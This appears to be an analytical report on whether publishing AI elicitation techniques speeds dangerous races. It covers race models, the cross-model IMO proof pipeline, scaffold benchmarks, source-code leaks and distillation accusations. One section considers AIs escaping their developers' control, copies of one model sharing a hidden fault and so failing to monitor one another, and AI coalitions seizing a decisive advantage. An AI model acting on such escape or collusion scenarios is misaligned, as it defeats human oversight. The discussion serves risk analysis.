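e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance helps. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

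Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations. Under unknown information, neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own. Under private information, each knows only its own. Under public information, each knows its own and the other's.

The extreme case, in which the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, comes very close to Bostrom's argument. There the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and η is the level of enmity. With the greatest possible enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a leader who is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one who is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe. The leader is as cautious as it can be without letting the rival overtake it.

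Cutting corners gains a state less when luck matters more. If two states know they are exactly equal, the model's equations give a safety level of 2/(mη), again capped at 1. With enmity (η) at 0.9, the risk of disaster is zero when m is 2, 56% when it is 5, 78% when it is 10 and 89% when it is 20. A close race is therefore very dangerous if small advantages decide it, but may be quite safe if luck matters more.

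Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one. A state that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners will help it or needlessly endanger a win, and it knows that its rival has the same difficulty. Whether public or private information is riskier depends on decisiveness, m. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was riskier when m was above about 6, and private information was riskier below that.

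Openness about capability can raise or lower the risk. If rivals learn that they are close, both cut back on safety to win. If they learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks and the stronger one can relax. When capabilities are private, a weak state never finds out that it has no real chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks. As decisiveness falls, states that can see each other's capabilities raise their safety levels faster than states that cannot.

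Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with historical cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving that they had them. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its 40. When the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, they publicly demonstrated a slight lead. The US government, which had not been in a hurry, gave its own satellite programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it.

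### What the model means for shared techniques

The model is about sharing information on capability, while Bostrom was mostly concerned with sharing the discoveries themselves, but it can still be applied to shared techniques. When both states' capabilities are public, their safety choices depend only on the gap between those capabilities. A technique that adds the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged, so neither state becomes more reckless. Sharing makes the race more dangerous only if it narrows the gap, for example by giving the trailing state something the leader already had.

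The draft offers some support for that fear. Emery and colleagues found that a narrower range of possible capabilities, which makes a close race more likely, never lowers the risk and often raises it. But a narrower range in this model also makes cutting corners more important relative to capability, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of closeness.

A closer race also leaves the loser with a powerful system. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the risk depend on the loser's safety level as well, it rose. A state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to rely on the other state's caution. The loser is also likely to be the weaker state, which tends to take more risks. If both safety levels count equally and enmity is 0.9, each state's safety level in the unknown case can fall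 by as much as 45%. This may be the most relevant result for techniques that leave many developers with comparable systems.

Bostrom worried about random, discontinuous advances, but Emery and colleagues suggested that a race of this kind may be safer than a predictable one. If more compute reliably produces better models, a slightly larger budget may settle the race, which in the model's terms means that decisiveness is high. Firms and states have less to gain from skimping on safety when nobody knows which idea will work.

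It is difficult to say which description fits elicitation techniques. Finding a new one involves a good deal of luck, which should make rivals more careful. Once everyone has it, that luck no longer matters, and the race depends more on compute and may also be closer. The model predicts the most danger under those conditions. It also covers only a single race with fixed capabilities, and it assumes that developers know how to make a system safe if they are willing to make the necessary sacrifices. Bostrom's example of the extra six months was about developers who still have to learn how to make a system safe.

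Enmity can reverse the effect of a smaller gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model published by GovAI, considers when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader, so a technique that helped it catch up could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarised this work as showing that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. Bostrom's warning is therefore most convincing for rivals who could tolerate each other's success.

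### Whether several systems could check one another

Optimists can reply that if several developers have AIs of similar capability, no single AI could easily do extreme damage. Even if its developer lost control of it, other AIs still under human control could stop it. Techniques that spread quickly would help keep the AIs closely matched.

Bostrom considered this a poor argument for openness, because having many AIs does not guarantee that any will stay under human control. He compared them to modern humans, whose competition with one another did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same template might also share a flaw. Openness makes this more likely, since labs can use one another's code instead of writing their own.

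For fixed models, the danger of a common flaw depends on what developers share. Copies of one open-weight model have the same weights, so they share any hidden fault and would be poor at monitoring each other. Models that different companies trained separately are more independent, and adopting the same prompt does not change their weights. But if they all run in the same scaffold, a security hole in that scaffold exposes them all.

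Systems can also fail together without sharing a flaw. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another. He expected that more advanced AIs might fail in new ways as they interacted. Even a stable balance of power among AIs might end if one AI or a coalition made a breakthrough that gave it a decisive advantage. Such a balance would also offer little protection against weapons that are much easier to use than to stop.

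He did describe conditions under which the optimists could be right. The AIs would need different goals, and none could be strong enough to seize control, alone or with allies. They might then compete for human customers much as companies do. Rival developers are more likely than a single developer to produce such a mixture, because nobody has much reason to build an AI that works toward someone else's goals.

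Bostrom doubted that this arrangement would last without a state powerful enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without such a state, he thought the situation might resemble 17th-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and human populations as small principalities that hope to survive by joining the winning side. Openness would probably produce more AIs and make them more alike, and he could not say which effect would matter more.

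## Does one technique work on every company's model?

The optimists' argument assumes that once rivals know a technique, they can use it on their own models. If a technique works only on the model it was invented for, publishing it does little to help rivals, and its discoverer keeps the benefit. The clearest case of a technique that also worked on other models comes from a mathematics competition in 2025. Experiments from 2026 with agents (models that use a scaffold to act over many steps) had more mixed results.

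### A public pipeline for the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems over two days. Contestants answer with written proofs, and in 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect solutions.

That July, two researchers wrote a program that gets such proofs out of a fixed model. Yang and Huang (2025), in *IMO 2025 Problem Solver*, published the code under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it. The program sends the model a series of prompts:

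1. The model drafts a complete proof.
2. The model gets its own draft back and improves it.
3. A different prompt tells the same model to act as an Olympiad grader. It checks the proof step by step, quotes each faulty passage and labels it either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the proof asserts something without establishing it.
4. The model corrects the proof in the light of the grader's report, and the new version goes back to the grader.
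5. The program accepts a proof that holds up under repeated checking and rejects one that keeps failing.

The grader's prompt gives an example of a critical error and an example of a justification gap. The critical error is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which is false when, for instance, A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 1. The justification gap is swapping a limit and an integral without proving that the swap is allowed. A model can do a limited amount of reasoning in one answer, and first drafts often contain both kinds of fault. Each round of the loop lets the model reason further and directs it to a particular weakness. Yang and Huang also recommended running 10 to 20 copies of the program at once on harder problems.

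They tried the pipeline on models from three companies:

| Model | Company | Baseline | Baseline in points | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31.6% | about 13 | five of six problems |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 21.4% | 9 | five of six problems |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38.1% | 16 | five of six problems |

All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini found an easy upper bound for the answer, but its attempted proof that nothing lower was possible relied on a false claim about where the tiles in the puzzle could lie. Checking and correcting can repair a proof, but here it did not supply the missing idea. The equal scores also don't show that the three models are equally good, because Problem 6 was so much harder than the rest that models of different strength could all get stuck there.

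### How far to trust the comparison

The baselines come from *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, before the answers can get into training data. Each baseline already includes a technique, because the test took the best of 32 candidate solutions to each problem, though Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes a best-of-4 setting for Gemini. The gain therefore doesn't come just from letting the model try more than once. Inference compute may still account for some of it, since the pipeline can run many copies for many rounds.

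MathArena's scores came from outside, whereas Yang and Huang described their successes as "internal runs" and seem to have checked the proofs themselves. They published the proofs in full, so any mathematician can look for mistakes. But the logs they posted are examples of successful runs, so readers can see that a model can solve a problem this way but not how often it does. They put the pipeline's accuracy at about 85.7%, although five perfect solutions out of six is 83.3%.

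The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time against simple comparisons of this kind. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints his remarks, in which he imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, suggests promising approaches and hands in only the best of their six solutions. Students who might not always win bronze under normal rules could then win gold reliably. The pipeline had some of the same advantages. At first it also had hints to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Gemini later solved both problems without the hints, using more compute, and Grok-4 and GPT-5 needed no hints.

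Tao's warning matters most for comparisons between AI and students. When judging whether a technique transfers between models, it matters more that the same method improved the results of three separately trained models. The evidence from GPT-5 is slightly weaker because the model came out after the competition, so its training data could in principle have included the problems.

A later test dealt with the grading problem. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Gemini scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among the 434 human contestants. This is good evidence that the pipeline works on new problems of another kind, though the test covered only one company's model.

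OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had scored 35 points, with three former Olympiad medallists grading its proofs. Google announced the same score only two days later, with official Olympiad coordinators grading its answers. Both companies had done new training. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes extra reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, along with a collection of good solutions and some general hints. OpenAI did not plan to release a model of that strength for several months.

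Yang and Huang released their code on 24 July, five days after OpenAI's announcement, and added versions for Grok-4 and GPT-5 on 18 August. They were outsiders and had got a comparable result from a model that anyone could pay to use. Epoch AI similarly attributed Google's own success to an overhang in earlier models.

### One scaffold, several models

The Olympiad pipeline requires little of a model beyond reading and writing text. An agent must also call tools in the format its scaffold uses, keep track of a long history and decide when the job is finished. Models differ more in how they handle these additional tasks.

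*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models in June 2026. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact by searching the web and reading a file. Starace used 139 of these tasks, from two difficulty levels, and gave each model three attempts at each task in each scaffold. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and choose the next action. The planner-actor-rater scaffold divides the work into three roles, one of which reviews progress and can ask for revisions. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

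On the harder tasks, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct by 19 percentage points on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, by 22 on Sonnet 4.6 and by 28 on Opus 4.7, which rose from 56% to 84%. The same change raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 6 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 2, and chance could explain both gains. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gain for Opus falls to 14 points.

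Gemini did better with the planner-then-executor scaffold than with planner-actor-rater, scoring 86% on the harder tasks compared with 75%. Haiku did worse with planner-then-executor, getting only 23% of the easier tasks right, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 got about 84% and 85% with the same scaffold.

Some of the Anthropic gains may come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The planning scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain Gemini's 11-point difference between them. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to keep costs predictable. With reasoning on, a model might do some of the planning itself, so the scaffolds might matter less.

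Starace had expected the choice of scaffold to matter less for more capable models. Anthropic's models fit that expectation on the easier tasks, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. They did not fit it on the harder tasks, where the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

The difference was even wider on *CORE-Bench v1.1*, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent reruns the code behind a scientific paper and reports a result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran several models in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task, and GPT-5.4 solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% in Codex CLI, a scaffold made by OpenAI, so anyone who had tried it only in CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated it.

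Judging from the logs, part of the reason may be that GPT-5.4 looked at an image of a chart to find its answer in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Models that turned to a chart after giving up on the original code were right only about half the time. Opus 4.6 also looked at charts far more often in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, yet it made no mistakes in CORE-Agent. It solved three fewer tasks in Claude Code, for a score of 92.3%, but that difference could easily be chance.

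### Home advantage

Anthropic and OpenAI both build scaffolds for their own models, and can train the models to work well in them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, looked for a home advantage in January 2026. Their benchmark consists of long jobs such as building a working board game, which take an average of 90 tool calls. For ten of its scenarios, they compared a scaffold of their own with toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are percentages of the requirements that each model met:

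| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's toolkit | OpenAI's toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| GLM-4.6 (open-weight) | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 (open-weight) | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Claude gained 20.5 percentage points in Anthropic's toolkit. Li and colleagues wrote this as 20.5%, but it is an improvement of about 40% over the starting score. GPT-5.2 lost 3.9 points in the same toolkit and gained only 1.3 in OpenAI's.

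The order of the companies also changed. GPT-5.2 was 6.6 points ahead of Claude in the researchers' scaffold, but Claude was 12.6 points ahead when each model used its own maker's toolkit. This result does not fit the optimists' expectation that a new technique will improve every company's model without changing their order. Ten scenarios are too few to establish the size of the effect, and Li and colleagues only inferred that joint training of model and toolkit caused it.

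With open-weight models, researchers can compare versions from before and after such training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, did so in August 2026. The usual way to make an open model good at programming is to fine-tune it on records of successful work, and most public records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. The team ran several models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. These are the percentages solved by two models that had trained on OpenHands records, and by the models they started from:

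| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, fine-tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, from 21 points to 44 in the first pair and from 14 to 29 in the second. Thangarajah and colleagues concluded that a model learns the patterns of one scaffold during this training, especially its way of planning.

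The results also support a milder reading, because fine-tuning improved scores in the other scaffolds too, with one exception. For Nebius, it added 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so the benefit was smaller outside OpenHands but still present. SWE-Lego gained even more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where most attempts contained no usable action because the model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read. That failure is weak evidence about the model's ability, and a small program that translates the format might well fix it.

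A scaffold can also be adapted to a model without changing the model. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (September 2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues had a coding agent improve scaffolds automatically. The agent read the scores and logs from each round, edited the scaffold's code and tested the result. Their method also had the agent keep notes on what it believed would help, predict the effect of each edit and correct the notes when a prediction failed. They optimised scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, and then swapped in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna without changing anything else.

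On GAIA, the scaffold kept its lead over the alternatives at all three reasoning-effort settings. But at the highest setting, a scaffold produced by the same process without the notes scored 11 points lower than the original, unoptimised one, so tuning for one model had made results worse on another.

The method with notes did badly on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated everyday apps by writing code. Its scaffold put the model's entire scratchpad back into the prompt at every turn. This worked for DeepSeek's model, which wrote briefly. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote more, exceeded the amount of text it could take in, and left 99 of 372 tasks unfinished at the highest setting. With those counted as failures, the scaffold solved 51.6% of the tasks, against 68.5% for the scaffold from the process without notes. On the tasks that every scaffold finished, the one with notes was still slightly ahead,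 so its strategy had carried over to Luna even though its assumption about how much the model writes was wrong.

### When the scaffold hardly matters

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found no advantage in running a model in its own company's scaffold. In *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, a note from February 2026, METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic compared scaffolds by time horizon, which is roughly the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses the scaffolds ReAct or Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals.

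Jurkovic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each company's scaffold beat the alternative. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times the text budget barely changed its result.

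This seems inconsistent with the same Claude model's 20-point gain in AgencyBench. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Jurkovic noted that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond. AgencyBench is closer to the conditions Claude Code and Codex were built for, because a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has missed.

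METR's comparison was also a harder test of the companies' scaffolds than it looks. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each company's scaffold was compared with the default that suited its model. Jurkovic used the ordinary GPT-5, not GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. Jurkovic doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could be substantial.

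The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in September 2026 that one of its open-weight models works well in almost any scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes tests of the model in eight configurations from six families of scaffold, including Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek's own. Its scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on a software engineering benchmark and from 84.1% to 90.6% on a benchmark of command-line work. DeepSeek's scaffold narrowly scored highest on the command-line tasks, and mini-SWE, a simple scaffold developed outside the company, scored highest on the software engineering tasks.

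DeepSeek attributed this to training on many environments, tool formats and styles of interaction. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's report doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Another model in the experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues was also trained on several formats. It scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. DeepSeek's model is many times larger, so size may have helped too.

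### What carries over, and what training changes

Drafting, checking, correcting and trying again carry over best between models because they need no special tools or formats. Planning first is similar. When Thangarajah and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models to write a short plan before starting, both improved by about 2 points in Claude Code and in OpenCode. The gain was small but appeared in every combination they tried. A procedure can carry over and still help little if the model already does something similar unprompted, which may be why GPT-5.5 gained so little from a planner and a rater.

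The details specific to one model transfer less well. They include the format of tool calls, how much history a scaffold feeds back, and when it prompts the model to change its approach. Developers can adjust many of these once they notice the problem. A rival who copies a scaffold should therefore expect some engineering work before it performs as it did for its inventor, and a poor first result doesn't prove that the idea fails on the rival's model.

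Training a model for its own scaffold is a more serious problem for the optimists, because part of the technique is then in the weights. DeepSeek did this too, even though its model is flexible. In a mode called Agent Team, a lead agent assigns work to teammates, and DeepSeek-AI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for delegating and communicating. On one set of programming tasks with an eight-hour limit, the best team configuration succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 20% for the best single agent. DeepSeek published the weights, but a company that kept its weights private could publish its entire scaffold and still keep much of the advantage, because anyone who copied the scaffold would lack a model trained to work in a team.

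Rivals can respond by training their own models for the same scaffold. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's toolkit, and Li and colleagues suggested that the models' developers may have trained them for it. A small amount of training can be enough. Thangarajah and colleagues collected just 576 successful runs in Claude Code, and a model trained on them also improved in scaffolds it had not trained in. So a weaker version of the optimists' premise holds. Rivals can usually use a published technique, but when it depends on training the model with the scaffold, they have to pay for a fine-tuning run and wait for the result.

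The pessimists' case depends on much less, because someone who wants to misuse a technique only needs it to work on one model they can get, not on every company's.

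## How fast techniques spread, and which ones are kept secret

A technique that works on every company's model still gives its discoverer an advantage until rivals learn about it. That period has ranged from almost nothing to well over a year, depending partly on whether the discoverer tried to hide the technique. Four cases have public dates:

| Technique | First known use | How it became public | Use by rivals |
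|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | July 2020, by users of GPT-3 | Google researchers published it in January 2022 | OpenAI used it to test GPT-4 by March 2023 |
| Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools | November 2024, by Anthropic | Anthropic published it the same month | OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google in April |
| Training a model to reason at length | September 2024, in OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek published a method in January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 |
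| The Claude Code scaffold | February 2025, by Anthropic | Anthropic exposed the source code by accident in March 2026 | Outsiders copied it within hours; use by rival labs is unknown |

These dates are approximate, because someone may have used a technique privately before its first known use, and a rival may have adopted it long before saying so.

### How step-by-step prompting spread

In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern dates the discovery of step-by-step prompting to July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected customers. Some early users reached the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it. They found that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems when they asked for the answer directly, but often got the right answer when they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem in steps.

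A forum post from that period, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, made a technique public, but using it still took patience and some skill. The post's author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two copies of the model, one to pick out the next number and one to keep the running total. The author thought anyone patient could reproduce this in an hour, but admitted to having almost given up several times while looking for the right prompts. A reader who pasted the same opening question into the game got much poorer results.

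Several people seem to have found it separately. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when GPT-3 came out, has written that it appeared more than once within two months of the release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Gwern lists later rediscoveries by the volunteer research group EleutherAI and by several academic teams. One of these, called "scratchpads", had models write down intermediate results, mainly when working through computer programs. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) places it before the Google paper that made the idea famous.

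*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a prompt that put eight solved examples, with their reasoning written out, before each question. On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics that Kojima and colleagues also used, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models from both OpenAI and Google. The paper that announced the method therefore included results from a competitor's model.

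Wei and colleagues also tested whether the wording mattered. Three people independently wrote the reasoning for the examples, and one of them wrote a second, terser version. All four versions beat ordinary prompting by a large margin. A company would struggle to protect a technique like this, because a rival who hears the general idea can write a prompt that works.

People have disagreed about how much the 18 months between discovery and publication mattered. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that the technique took years to spread beyond a small group around AI Dungeon, and that this slowed AI progress. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, since the labs already knew the idea and it caught on once models were good enough to benefit.

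The experiments by Wei and colleagues support Christiano's view on this point. Only models with around 100 billion weights improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompts. Gwern suggests this is because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes five steps correctly only 59% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 95% of the time. In 2020, few people had access to a model as large as GPT-3, and even GPT-3 made many mistakes.

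Nobody gained much of a lead from those 18 months either. The players who found the technique had no model of their own. OpenAI had one, but even if its staff thought of the technique first, Google still used it to beat the GSM8K record held by a specially trained version of GPT-3.

### A shared standard and a withheld method

Anthropic wanted its rivals to use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools and data. A developer who wants several companies' models to read a calendar can write one connection that works in every scaffold that supports the format, instead of a separate one for each company. OpenAI and Google both announced support within five months of the protocol's release.

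Anthropic had good reason to share its standard, because a standard is useful only if others adopt it, and every tool people write for this one also works with Claude. The case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly companies share techniques that would put them ahead. But the standard does make later techniques easier to copy, as Hanson expected of shared standards, because a scaffold can keep the same tools when someone swaps in another company's model.

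OpenAI took the opposite approach with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When o1 came out in September 2024, OpenAI showed users a summary of the reasoning but hid the full text and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in a similar way, and published its weights and a paper on how to train such a model.

This was a training method rather than an elicitation technique, and it cost far more to use than a new prompt. The case suggests that even expensive ideas can reach rivals quickly. OpenAI's release probably helped, because it showed that the approach worked. Outsiders likewise published the Olympiad pipeline within days of OpenAI's announcement.

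OpenAI's lead was at least four months, since it must have had the method for some time before it announced o1. DeepSeek may also have drawn on OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Neither claim establishes how much OpenAI's models contributed to R1.

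Four months is about the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive, and only at the fastest pace of progress he considered.

### Open code, staff moves and leaks

Many scaffolds are open-source, so anyone can read each change as soon as the developers publish it. Vaughan, in *Don't Blame the LLM*, summarises a July 2026 study by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan of how often scaffolds release new versions. OpenAI's Codex CLI averaged 12.4 releases a week, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3, and the independent scaffold OpenCode 18, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code.

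A rival who copies the newest version of a scaffold does not necessarily get a better one. One study tested 35 successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen Code on 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no statistically significant improvement over time, although the amount of text the model processed nearly doubled. Some of that variation is probably chance, given the small number of tasks. Still, most of the changes can't have been worth copying, and a competitor would have to work out which ones were.

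People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argued in 2023 that Chinese companies could attract leading researchers with salaries in the millions, or hire them for laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began his career in AI at one of those laboratories. The article also predicted that industrial espionage would narrow the gap further. Staff moves matter most for knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which attempted tricks failed. It is difficult to date when this knowledge spreads, because new employees rarely disclose which ideas they brought with them.

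Companies sometimes publish their secrets by mistake. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public library of software packages, in a scrambled form that people can run but not easily read. On 30 March 2026, it published a release containing a file that translates the scrambled code back into the original. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file the next day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that copies of the complete code were on GitHub within hours. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release.

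The leak contained more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, users had already made over 40,000 copies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the code revealed the agent's overall design, how it connects to tools and how it carries out tasks. The code also let competitors read about unreleased features, including two called Kairos and autoDream.

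The leak did not include Claude's weights, so a rival with the code would still lack any benefit from training Claude for its scaffold.

A company can tighten its security, pay its staff more and check its software packages more carefully, but it cannot stop others from having the same idea. Others are most likely to independently rediscover simple techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, and techniques that address a problem everyone has noticed.

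### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also copy what a technique achieves without learning how it works. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes adversarial distillation, which is done without the model owner's permission, from authorised distillation, such as a company making a small model from its own large one.

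A model trained on a stronger model's answers may learn to produce similar answers without the hidden prompt or scaffold that the stronger model used. Keeping the technique secret is therefore only a partial defence, because anyone who can buy the answers can train on them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

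The requests concentrated on programming, using tools and working as an agent, the abilities that scaffolds also draw on most. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produced material for training a model to reason, though it did not expose Claude's original reasoning. Other requests had Claude grade answers so that its scores could guide another model's reinforcement learning. Moonshot also later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

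Anthropic also saw a rival, MiniMax, redirect nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax still had to collect enough answers and finish training before it could benefit, so catching up would have taken much longer than a day.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms, but its post does not include the underlying records. The post also argues for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The number of exchanges measures how much data the companies collected but not how much their models improved. Anthropic wrote that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copied capabilities, but did not estimate how large a part.

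Others soon made similar accusations. According to Mahmood's written testimony to a congressional committee, OpenAI sent the committee a memo that same month accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which breaks the American companies' terms of service. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a White House memo from April. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that, according to CyberScoop, called distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

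China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

The ministry was right on that last point. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. American developers also build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*), although that is legal where the licence allows it.

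Even the owner of a model can find it hard to tell whether a rival has copied it. In July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to know whether Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

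### What companies have stopped publishing

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gave the model's test results but no details of its size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K with a test setup that included step-by-step prompting, a method Google researchers had published. OpenAI was using published work while keeping its own methods private, as Kokotajlo assumes in his model.

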